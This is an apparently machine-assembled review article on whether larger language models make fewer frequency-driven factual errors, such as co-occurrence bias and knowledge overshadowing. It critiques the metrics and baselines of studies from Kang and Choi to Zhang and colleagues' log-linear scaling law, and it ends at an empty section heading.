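# Model scale and frequency-driven factual errors in language models

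## Frequency-driven errors and how to measure the effect of scale

A frequency-driven error is a wrong answer that a language model gives because that answer was more common in its training text than the right one. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) imagine a collection of documents in which "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times, "Ottawa" 19 times and "London" 8 times. A model that relies heavily on these counts completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto".

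Researchers disagree about whether larger models make fewer of these errors. Some report that the bias toward common answers persists or even gets stronger as models grow. Others report that larger models correctly answer far more questions about obscure facts. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things, and some of it because they compare models that differ in more than size.

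### How a model picks up facts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Current models have billions or trillions of them. In likelihood training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). No separate step enters facts into a database. A model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" because training made "Ottawa" probable after those words.

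This objective does not reward co-occurrence itself. After the words "The capital of Canada is", ordinary text nearly always continues with "Ottawa", so a model that took full account of the word "capital" would have no reason to prefer Toronto. The error arises when the prediction depends on "Canada" and hardly at all on "capital". Kang and Choi count two words as co-occurring if they appear in the same document, and co-occurrence bias is a preference for the word that appears most often with the subject over the correct answer. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a closely related failure they call knowledge overshadowing, in which a prompt combines two conditions and the model answers as if the rarer one were absent. In their example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning names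 Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. If A is the common condition and B the rare one, p(answer | A, B) is about equal to p(answer | A).

Most facts appear rarely in text. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank k appears about 1/k times as often as the most common item. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" appears 69,971 times and "of", the second most common word, 36,411 times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that facts in web text follow a roughly similar curve. Suppose a training text contains a million different facts on an exact Zipf curve and mentions the most common one a million times. Fact number 1,000 then appears 1,000 times, fact number 100,000 appears ten times, and half of all the facts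 appear only once or twice. The thousand most common facts account for about 52% of all mentions. The many facts with only a few mentions each make up the long tail. The literature has no single definition of long-tail knowledge, as the survey notes, and studies draw the line between rare and common in different places.

Researchers cannot read trillions of words to count every statement of a fact, so they use approximate measures. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, even if they don't say where he was born. This method requires the training text, which the developers of many commercial models keep private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) therefore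 uses the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, use the number of Wikipedia pages about an entity across languages, along with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia. Page views measure public interest, which is only loosely related to what a given model saw in training, so "rare" is less precise in studies that rely on them.

### Larger models and larger training sets

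"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters or the amount of training text. Here it means parameters unless otherwise stated. More parameters give a model more room to store a rare fact, while more text adds mentions of it. If the added text has the same mix as the old, doubling the training text raises the hypothetical Canadian counts to 492 for Toronto and 38 for Ottawa, but the ratio between them remains 13 to 1. The corresponding measure for facts is the imbalance ratio, the number of training examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare fact it competes with. It also stays the same when the added text has the same mix.

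Developers rarely change model size or the amount of training text alone. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which draws on more than 400 training runs, recommends doubling the number of training tokens with every doubling of model size. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind trained the 1-billion-parameter version of its open Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion version on 4 trillion, the 12-billion version on 12 trillion and the 27-billion version on 14 trillion. A comparison of the smallest and largest models therefore involves a 27-fold difference in size and a 7-fold difference in training text. Google DeepMind also used distillation to train all four, meaning that each learned to match the token probabilities of another, "teacher" model, so some of what a small Gemma model stores may come from the teacher's predictions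 about the text.

Comparisons across companies are even looser. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model is about 37 times the size of the largest Gemma 3 model but was trained on only slightly more text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (32 billion) to process each token, so it is not obvious whether its size should be counted as 1 trillion or 32 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

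Measuring the effect of size requires keeping the training text constant. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. If the largest model gets a fact right and the smallest gets it wrong, extra text cannot be the reason. However, the largest model is small by the standards of 2026, and it was trained on only about 25 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 500 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so it might have learned some of the rare facts it misses if it had been trained for longer.

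### Four measures

The most direct measure is the fraction of questions about rare facts that a model answers correctly. *When Not to Trust Language Models* sorts questions by the popularity of their subject and computes accuracy at each level. This accuracy is probably what users care about most, but it treats all wrong answers alike, whether a model names Toronto or Paris as the capital of Canada.

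The popularity gap is accuracy on common facts minus accuracy on rare facts. It can widen while a model improves on both, because accuracy on common facts improves faster. Once a model answers nearly every question about common facts correctly, any further gain on rare facts narrows the gap.

The competitor share is the fraction of a model's wrong answers that are more frequent in the training text than the right answer. Kang and Choi measure frequency by co-occurrence with the subject. Ni and colleagues use both co-occurrence and the answer's overall popularity, which can give different results. For example, if the question is who directed a film, a better-known director is a popular wrong answer but may never appear in the same document as the film, while the film's producer may be fairly obscure but constantly appear alongside it.

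A high competitor share does not by itself show that frequency caused the errors. Suppose the right answer has rank r by frequency among n candidates. A model that picks a wrong candidate at random will pick a more frequent one with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1), which is about 90% for a right answer that ranks 90th out of 100. If the right answer is the most frequent candidate, the share is necessarily zero. A competitor share for rare facts is therefore weak evidence of frequency bias unless it is compared with a baseline like this one.

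The remaining measure is the rate at which a model gives the common answer to the rare query. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, define it on pairs of statements that share some of their wording. One of their examples pairs "Happy New", which continues with "Year", with "Happy Groundhog", which continues with "Day". Their hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that the model gives the common answer ("Year") to the rare prompt ("Happy Groundhog"). The denominator here is all rare prompts, including those the model gets right. They then divide by RR, the recall rate, which is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the common prompt:

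R = HR / RR

Dividing HR by RR matters when the models differ in size, because a small model that has barely learned "Happy New Year" will seldom produce "Year" after "Happy Groundhog" either. If RR rises from 20% in a small model to 90% in a large one while HR rises from 10% to 45%, HR more than quadruples but R stays at 0.5. R can also mislead, since it can fall because a model has become better at the common statement, with no change on the rare one.

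A constructed example shows how much the four measures can differ. A small model and a large model answer the same 100 questions about rare facts, and each question has one common competitor. The small model gets 20 right and gives the competitor in 40 of its 80 errors. The large model gets 60 right and gives the competitor in 32 of its 40 errors. Both models also answer the same 100 questions about common facts, and the small model gets 50 right while the large model gets 95.

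| Measure | Small model | Large model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on rare facts | 20% | 60% | better |
| Popularity gap | 30 points | 35 points | worse |
| Competitor share | 50% | 80% | worse |
| Common answer given to rare query (HR) | 40% | 32% | better |

In this example, scale reduces frequency-driven errors, but by less than it reduces other errors. On the same 100 questions, frequency-driven errors fall from 40 with the small model to 32 with the large one, while other errors fall from 40 to 8. The competitor share therefore rises, and someone who looked only at that share could mistake the result for inverse scaling, the term for performance on a task that gets worse as models get larger.

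When each question has a single competitor, as here, a simple identity connects three of the measures:

rate of the common answer = (1 − accuracy on rare facts) × competitor share

This gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the small model and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the large one. The rate rises with size only if the competitor share grows by a larger factor than the errors shrink. There is also a selection effect. The 40 questions that the large model misses are probably the hardest of the 100, with the rarest right answers and the strongest competitors, and the small model might also have a high competitor share on those 40. Comparing the two shares on questions that both models miss would be fairer.

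### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that the bias is a fixed property of likelihood training. Zhang and colleagues (2024) call overshadowing "a fundamental property of autoregressive language models", which are models that produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Roughly, frequent continuations contribute most of the training signal, so the parameters end up favouring them, and a larger network trained on the same objective does the same. On this account, the rate of common answers to rare queries should stay well above zero at any model size. It should follow the imbalance ratio, and extra mentions of the rare fact should help little if mentions of the common fact increase in proportion. The errors should also occur on facts that the model has demonstrably stored. Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that larger models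 compress their training text more efficiently and merge rare statements into common ones as they do so, in which case the rate should rise with size.

The rival explanation is a coverage gap. A model that has not stored the answer to a question usually outputs something anyway, and a common word is a reasonable guess. If the model has stored only that the answer is a Canadian city, "Toronto" will be right more often than most alternatives. The error then occurs because the fact is missing, not because the bias overrides a stored fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes scale as lowering how popular a fact must be for a model to memorise it reliably, although its forecast for the far tail is pessimistic. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) likewise describes larger models as storing rarer facts. If this explanation is right, frequency-driven errors should disappear fact by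 fact as models store more, and the remaining errors should cluster among facts still too rare to be stored reliably. The absolute number of mentions should matter a great deal, and the imbalance ratio should stop mattering once the model has stored the rare fact.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because both predict lower accuracy on rare facts and wrong answers that lean toward common words. A high competitor share in any one model therefore cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when model size grows while the training text stays the same, most of all on facts that a model already stores.

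*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from recalling it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on, for instance by completing the original passage. It recalls the fact if it can answer a question about it without that context. A model could encode the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital and still answer "Toronto" when asked without that context. That would count against the simplest version of the coverage gap, in which storing a fact is enough to get it right. It would support a fixed bias only if such failures persisted as models grew and the wrong answers were the common competitors. The second condition is needed because a model can also fail to recall a fact for reasons unrelated to a competitor, such as a question that reverses the order in which the training text presented the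 fact.

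## The co-occurrence study of GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-4

Kang and Choi tested models from 125 million parameters up to GPT-4 and concluded that scaling improves accuracy on factual questions but does not remove co-occurrence bias. Their data support the claim about accuracy. Whether they support the claim about bias depends on how bias is defined, and Kang and Choi published figures for only one model on the most direct measure, the competitor share.

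### How the test worked

The questions come from LAMA-TREx, a collection of facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). It covers 41 relations, including place of birth, employer and manufacturer. A template turns each fact into a sentence that stops just before the answer ("The capital of Canada is"). Kang and Choi kept only facts whose answer is a single entry in the vocabulary of every open model they tested. That left 29,518 facts, of which 8,856 formed the test set. Because of this filter, the answers are mostly familiar words like Kyoto and Nokia, so a rare fact in this study is one whose answer seldom appears with its particular subject.

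The score is hits@1, the fraction of questions on which the model ranks the right answer first. When a question had several valid answers, Kang and Choi removed all but the one being tested before ranking. They also limited the candidate words, since a model may well continue "The capital of Canada is" with "the" or "a". The loosest setting excludes only such very common words. A tighter one allows any word that answers some question in the dataset, and the tightest allows only answers to questions about the same relation, so the model picks a capital from a list of capitals.

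GPT-Neo (125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) are open imitations of OpenAI's GPT-3. All four learned from the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. Kang and Choi counted the Pile documents that mention both subject and answer, and used this count to compute

P(answer | subject) = documents with both / documents with the subject

This measure is a share, so it can be high even for a fact that appears in very few documents. If a village appears in one document and that document names its country, the share is 100%, although the model had only one chance to learn the fact. Conversely, Nokia, which owns Bell Labs, appears with it in 1,744 documents, but Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167. The measure is therefore more like the imbalance ratio than the document counts of Kandpal and colleagues.

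### Accuracy by size and co-occurrence

In the zero-shot setting, where the models get no additional training, accuracy was higher for larger models and for shorter lists of allowed answers. Kang and Choi then finetuned the models, training them further on the other 20,662 facts. Finetuning substantially raised accuracy on the test facts and nearly eliminated the effects of model size and list length. Larger models probably did better in the zero-shot setting partly because they were better at predicting what kind of word should come next, which the small models could learn from finetuning.

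With the tightest candidate lists, a simple baseline that always picked the candidate co-occurring most with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as good as GPT-J. A model heavily biased toward co-occurrence would therefore still get roughly 60 of every 100 questions right, and only the other 40 or so can reveal its bias.

Kang and Choi next sorted the facts into bins by P(answer | subject) and plotted accuracy in each. At every model size, accuracy was lower where P(answer | subject) was lower, both before and after finetuning. The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI has not released the training text of these models, so Kang and Choi used the Pile as a stand-in, and they included only questions whose answers were in the newer models' vocabulary. Much stronger models still did worse on rare pairings, but OpenAI has not disclosed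 the size of GPT-4, so the results don't show how the effect changes per added parameter.

### GPT-J's wrong answers

Kang and Choi examined the questions GPT-J got wrong. The model placed Yutaka Abe's death in Tokyo (43 shared documents) instead of Kyoto (14), the origin of *La Promesse* in France (3,420) instead of Belgium (87), and Tim Mitchell's birth in London (246) instead of Detroit (19). That last count is doubtful because many people are called Tim Mitchell and a search for the name can't separate them.

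Overall, 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. The table shows how this competitor share changes with the rarity of the right answer. The first column gives the average percentage of documents mentioning the subject that also contain the right answer, and the second gives the same percentage for GPT-J's answer.

| Right answer | GPT-J's wrong answer | Competitor share |
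|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All failures: 46% | 35% | 38% |

The first row is 0% by construction, since no word can appear in more documents about the subject than an answer that appears in all of them.

The bottom row is less damning than the paper's conclusion suggests. Averaged over all failures, GPT-J's wrong answers co-occurred with the subject less than the right answers did. If the 38% comes from the setting with the tightest lists, where GPT-J missed about 40 of every 100 questions, then it gave a more frequent competitor on about 15 of every 100. The co-occurrence baseline also missed about 40, but by design nearly all of its wrong answers were more frequent competitors, so GPT-J was clearly not just following the counts.

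The competitor share rises from 0% to 95% mainly because the threshold drops, so the rise is not strong evidence that the bias gets worse for rare facts. The threshold is the share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer, and it falls from 100% in the top row of the table to 1% in the bottom row. At 1%, almost any wrong answer with some connection to the subject will clear it. The share of documents containing GPT-J's wrong answers changes much less, from 42% to 26%. Kang and Choi take the 26% as a sign that models prefer words that co-occur often enough with the subject. That may be true, but they give no figure for the average candidate to compare it with.

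The study also gives no chance baseline for the competitor share. One could be computed for each row by averaging the fraction of wrong candidates that co-occur with the subject more than the right answer does. Even that baseline would probably favor the bias hypothesis too much, because a model that knows nothing about a subject will still tend to name well-known places and companies. A stricter version would swap the model's wrong answers between subjects within the same relation. If the city GPT-J wrongly named as one person's place of death also co-occurs with most other people more than their correct places of death do, then the model tends to name famous cities regardless of the subject, and co-occurrence with the particular subject explains little.

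Random errors would produce the second row's 15% share only if 15% of the wrong candidates appeared with the subject more often than the right answer, which appears in 72% of the subject's documents. That is unlikely with hundreds of capitals as candidates, so some of the preference in the upper rows is probably real. The 95% in the lowest row is the most striking figure and the hardest to interpret.

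### Rare facts after finetuning

Kang and Choi also tested the finetuned models on the facts used for finetuning. All but the smallest model memorised most of these facts, but accuracy was lower for those whose subject and answer rarely co-occur in the Pile. The models were finetuned on each fact three times, which may have been too few to outweigh a wrong answer that appears with the subject in hundreds of documents. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu offer another possible reason, arguing that models finetuned on a small amount of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

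As a remedy, Kang and Choi removed up to half of the finetuning facts, starting with those whose answers co-occur most with their subjects. Compared with removing facts at random, this improved accuracy on rare facts from the original training set and lowered it on common ones. The comparison is biased towards targeted removal, because random removal discards half of the rare facts while targeted removal keeps nearly all of them. On new facts, the two methods performed about the same.

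### What the study shows about scale

The claim that scale does not remove the bias rests on accuracy plots that show a popularity gap at each model size. Such a gap can persist while frequency-driven errors fall. Kang and Choi also give no slope or other statistic for the plots, so readers can't tell whether the gap narrowed between 125 million and 6 billion parameters.

The competitor share would be more informative, but the study reports it only for GPT-J. Without the same table for the three GPT-Neo models, readers can't tell how the share changes with model size. All four models and the Pile are public, so researchers could still compute the missing tables, ideally on questions that every model gets wrong.

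### Earlier causal estimates for BERT

Co-occurrence can correlate with a model's answers without causing them. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the causal effect of co-occurrence on answers without retraining any models on altered text. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. For each subject, they compared the word that shares the most sentences with it against the runner-up. They also changed the relation in some prompts, such as replacing "Safari is a product of" with "Safari was sold to". A model that answers "Apple" to both may be answering based on "Safari" alone.

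The subject-object effect is how much more often, in percentage points, a model gives a word because that word is the one that appears most often with the subject. It was 18.54 for BERT-base and 19.81 for BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters. The pattern-object effect is the same measure for words that often appear with the question's phrasing, whatever the subject. It fell from 12.42 in BERT-base to 9.27 in BERT-large. A model that always answered correctly would score close to zero on both, so the effects don't simply reflect correct answers that are common.

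The fall in the pattern-object effect is probably noise. Elazar and colleagues also measured 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. These versions averaged 9.12 on the pattern-object effect, almost the same as BERT-large, and 17.83 on the subject-object effect, with a standard deviation of 0.58. BERT-large's subject-object effect is more than three standard deviations above that average, which hints at a slightly stronger effect in the larger model, but there was only one BERT-large. In four sizes of ALBERT, a related model, the subject-object effect ranged from 13.95 to 16.52 with no clear trend. The estimates also assume that the analysis includes every factor that influences both co-occurrence and the model's answers, which nobody can verify.

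### Measurements on open training text in 2025 and 2026

The models in both studies, BERT, GPT-J and GPT-4, are far behind those of 2026. Later work also has better data, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes Dolma, the text its OLMo models were trained on. Researchers can therefore count what appears in the training data of models of different sizes. None of the studies below compares the competitor share with chance at several model sizes, but each measures something related.

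Two studies suggest that larger models need fewer examples. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for relations where one linear formula converts a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. These formulas worked reliably once subjects and answers co-occurred in the pretraining data about 4,000 times on average for OLMo-1B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 1,000 for OLMo-7B. The researchers decline to draw a conclusion about size from only three models. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models of several sizes and designs trained on the same text, and found that most performed similarly on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

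*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He et al., 2025) tested models on the same fact stated in both directions. OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. For married couples in which one name appears at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times, the 13-billion-parameter model recognised 33.7% of marriages when the frequent name came first and 14.6% when the rare name did. The 32-billion-parameter model recognised 70.9% and 45.0%. The gap widened from 19 to 26 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.6, so whether the asymmetry grew with model size depends on the measure. The test contained only true statements, so a greater tendency to answer "yes" would also raise a model's score.

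The clearest sign that larger models track frequency more closely comes from Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, then asked both models which of two names was more popular. The rank correlation between the models' judgments and the counts (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.737 for the smaller model and 0.795 for the larger. When the models instead rated each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000, the correlations were 0.614 and 0.753. These results don't measure factual errors, since a model could rank Toronto above Ottawa in popularity and still name the right capital. The study shows that the frequency information behind the bias gets more accurate with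 scale, but it does not show whether larger models make more errors because of it.

The study also casts doubt on Wikipedia page views as a measure of rarity. Across all 2,000 names, page views correlated well with training counts (0.755), but among the 200 rarest names of each type the average correlation was only 0.101.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) use a multiple-choice test in which they vary the popularity of the wrong options, measured by page views. In one version, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. Across the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy improved with size, but the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option stayed between −0.82 and −0.89. They conclude that the bias does not diminish with size.

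This correlation has the same problem as Kang and Choi's lowest row. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any mistake means choosing a more popular option. If there were no ties and no overlap in popularity between right and wrong options, random guessing among four options would give a correlation of −0.75. A better check is to compare accuracy with a version in which every wrong option is less popular. On questions from one dataset, Llama-3-8B got 45.5% right with popular wrong options and 44.9% with unpopular ones, and Qwen2.5-7B got 42.0% and 41.8%. Popular wrong options did not lower accuracy overall, although the authors note that famous names that have little to do with the question may be easier to rule out.

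For newer commercial models, the test did show lower accuracy when the wrong options were popular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% with popular wrong options and 67.3% with unpopular ones. But the same results say that, with popular wrong options, it chose from the more popular half of the options 50.5% of the time. The right answer was the least popular option in that condition, so a score of 58.7% would leave at most 41.3% of choices for the more popular half. These figures need correction before they can count as evidence about scale.

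In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown frequencies by writing profiles of fictional people. They made surnames predict details such as birth city, and varied the strength of this association. Models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters recalled the profiles less accurately as surnames became more predictive, and this also happened in the larger models. This is better evidence for a persistent bias than the accuracy plots for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, because only the misleading association changed. However, the study covers a narrow range of small models, and its association came from surnames, so it doesn't directly test a rare fact against a common competitor.

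## The knowledge overshadowing experiments

In two papers, from 2024 and 2025, Zhang and colleagues put a rare fact and a common competitor into a model's training data and counted how often the model gave the common answer to the rare question. They concluded that the error rate rises with the logarithm of model size. The experiments show that errors become more frequent as the imbalance ratio grows, but the evidence on size is much weaker because the larger models also had different pretraining and about 16 times as many training updates.

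### One training set, step by step

The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes one complete training set of six statements. Each statement has the same opening question ("Where was this event location?"), followed by a short description of an event and then a place. The place is Dubai in five statements and Istanbul in the sixth. In one Dubai statement, the composer Sylvano Bussotti discovers a passion for jazz. In the Istanbul statement, the toy-car maker Majorette decides to move its headquarters from Paris to London. The descriptions come from CounterFact, a collection of false statements, and the places are unrelated to them, so a model can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

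The model trains on sets like this for 40 epochs (passes through the data). It then receives the question and the Majorette event without the answer, and a response of "Dubai" counts as overshadowing. The measure is again R = HR/RR, where HR is the rate of the common answer on rare prompts and RR is its rate on common prompts. Suppose there are ten such sets, each with its own pair of places. If the model gives the common answer to 45 of the 50 common prompts and 3 of the 10 rare ones, RR is 90%, HR is 30% and R is 33%.

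Nothing about Majorette suggests Istanbul, so the model can only get this answer right by memorising it. Until then, "Dubai" is a sensible guess, since it is correct for five of the six statements that begin with this question. A high R may therefore mean only that the model has not yet learned the rare statement. Neither paper reports HR and RR separately or shows how accuracy on rare prompts changes with model size. These results would help readers tell whether a model has not learned a fact or has learned it but suppresses it.

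Zhang and colleagues describe each set by its relative popularity P, which is the imbalance ratio (5 in this example), and its relative length L:

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six are shared, so L = 7. When L is large, only a small part of the prompt indicates the rare answer. The Majorette prompt has a five-word question and a ten-word event, which gives a low L of 1.5 if we count words instead of tokens, although the appendix lists L = 5 as the default for these experiments.

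Zhang and colleagues also built synthetic statements from random tokens, which let them set P and L exactly. With P = L = 5, all six statements in a set start with the same four tokens, followed by one token unique to each. The five common statements share an answer token, and the rare statement has a different one.

### The 2024 results

Before training any models, Zhang and colleagues looked for overshadowing in OLMo-7B and searched its training text, Dolma. When they asked the model for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men. They counted 431 mentions of the male version of the condition in Dolma and none of the female version, so it is unclear whether the model had any rare knowledge to suppress. Their question about male nurses is a better example because Dolma does mention the rare condition, 5,124 times, compared with 112,177 for the common one, a ratio of about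 22 to 1. The model's list included a woman and a man from soccer.

The main experiments finetuned five models on four kinds of question: the time of an event, its location, a person's gender, and negated descriptions such as "who is not a renowned physicist". The table shows R, in percent, for the time questions, whose answers were randomly assigned future years.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
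|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 43.0 | 55.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 45.9 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 50.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |

At 100:1, Llama-2-7B gave the common year to rare prompts 70.5% as often as to common ones, while Pythia-410M did so only 26.3% as often. R at 100:1 varied less for location, from 60.0% for Pythia-410M to 76.0% for GPT-J. Negation was the hardest task for Llama-2-7B, with R already at 72.7% at 10:1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that overshadowing increases with model size, and compared this inverse scaling to earlier results from Memo Trap, a test built on altered proverbs.

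On the synthetic statements they tested nine models, including five sizes of Pythia.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
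| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

They also lengthened the shared part of the prompt to as much as 100 times the length of the distinguishing part, which raised R. R rose less in larger models, where it was already high for short prompts.

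### The log-linear law

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to each of the three factors:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

S is the number of parameters, γ sets how steeply R rises with size, and S_c is the size at which the fitted rate would be zero. The constants in the other two formulas play the same roles. Each formula describes runs in which one factor varied and the others stayed fixed. For the size formula, P and L were both 5, and the models ranged from Pythia-160M to a 13-billion-parameter Llama. The plot of the fitted line has a vertical axis that runs from about 20% to 40%.

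Under the size formula, every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points to the rate. Suppose the rate rises from 20% at 160 million parameters to 40% at 13 billion, or about 10.5 points per tenfold increase. A model with 1 trillion parameters should then have a rate of about 60%, even though the common answer has only five times as many training statements as the rare one.

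No such line can hold everywhere, because HR and RR are probabilities. The illustrative line reaches zero at about 2 million parameters and is negative below that. R can exceed 100% only if a model gives the common answer more often to the rare prompt than to the common one. The popularity formula exceeds 100% within the tested range. In the 2024 synthetic results for Llama-2-7B, a logarithmic line through the rates at 10:1 and 50:1 predicts 104% at 100:1, where the measured rate was 100.0%. A curve that levels off, or one that rises and later falls, can look straight over a limited range of sizes, so a good fit in that range is weak evidence about models with a trillion parameters.

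#### Predicting the rates of finetuned models

The next test was whether the formulas, fitted on synthetic data, could predict R for models finetuned on natural-language tasks. The tasks now included logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. The relative prediction error is

|predicted rate − actual rate| / actual rate

and it averaged 8.0%. If the actual rate is 30%, an error of that size means a prediction of 27.6% or 32.4%.

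That is a small error, but it doesn't show that size matters. For the five Pythia models in the 2024 synthetic table, a forecast of 79% for every model would have an average error of only 1.6%. The 2025 paper includes no comparison with a forecast that ignores size.

The prediction method is also unclear. Although P and L were nominally 5 in each size experiment, the plotted rates run from roughly 15% to 35% for location and from 35% to 60% for negation. A single line with fixed constants would predict the same rate for both tasks at a given model size, so it could not fit both. Zhang and colleagues presumably adjusted the constants for each task, but they don't explain how. If they used the finetuned results to do this, the 8.0% measures how well a line fits existing data, not how well it predicts new data.

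#### Changes in the published version

The formulas, the 8.0% figure and the training settings are the same in the February 2025 preprint and the July 2025 conference version in *Findings of ACL*, but the number of synthetic statements changed from 11,800 to 118,000. The larger number is probably correct, since the construction in the appendix gives 118,800. Both versions list the synthetic training data as 19.6 million tokens in the text but 1.96 million in a table.

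In the published version, Zhang and colleagues also defend the size claim at greater length. They cite earlier work on inverse scaling and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022), which they say shows a growing gap between the memorisation of frequent and infrequent text. But this gap, like the popularity gap, can grow while errors on rare facts fall.

#### Examples from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen

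The 2025 paper also gives a few examples from leading models of the time. When asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o put the chance of finding it alive at 0% if the question was short and at 50% if it included a longer description of the box. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper on scaling laws to "Kaplan, Yi Tay", adding Kaplan, the author of a better-known paper on the subject. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model answered Yoshua Bengio.

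These are anecdotes about models that newer ones have replaced. The paper gives no error rates or comparison by model size for them, and the developers have not published their training text. The longer cat prompt also contained more of the original thought experiment, so its wording may have mattered more than its length.

### Compression and over-generalization

Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing occurs when a model represents the distinguishing words poorly and so relies on the shared words, which in the example favour Dubai. They attribute the effect of model size to compression, saying that larger models merge rare statements into common patterns.

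This mechanism is possible, but it leaves out that a larger model also has more room to store exceptions. Compression can preserve them, since a compact description of the training set could be "Dubai, except for Majorette". The exception is worth storing because leaving it out raises the training loss every time the statement appears.

In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues sought evidence of over-generalization by measuring how similar the parameter changes from different training examples were. Greater similarity, which they treat as a sign of generalization, went along with higher R. However, raising the imbalance ratio would increase both even if the compression account were wrong. At 100:1, nearly every statement in a set has the same answer, so the examples pull the parameters in similar directions, and the rare statement also has more competition. More persuasively, increasing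 weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training, also increased both generalization and R. This shows that the training method affects overshadowing, but not that larger models overshadow more.

#### The generalization bound

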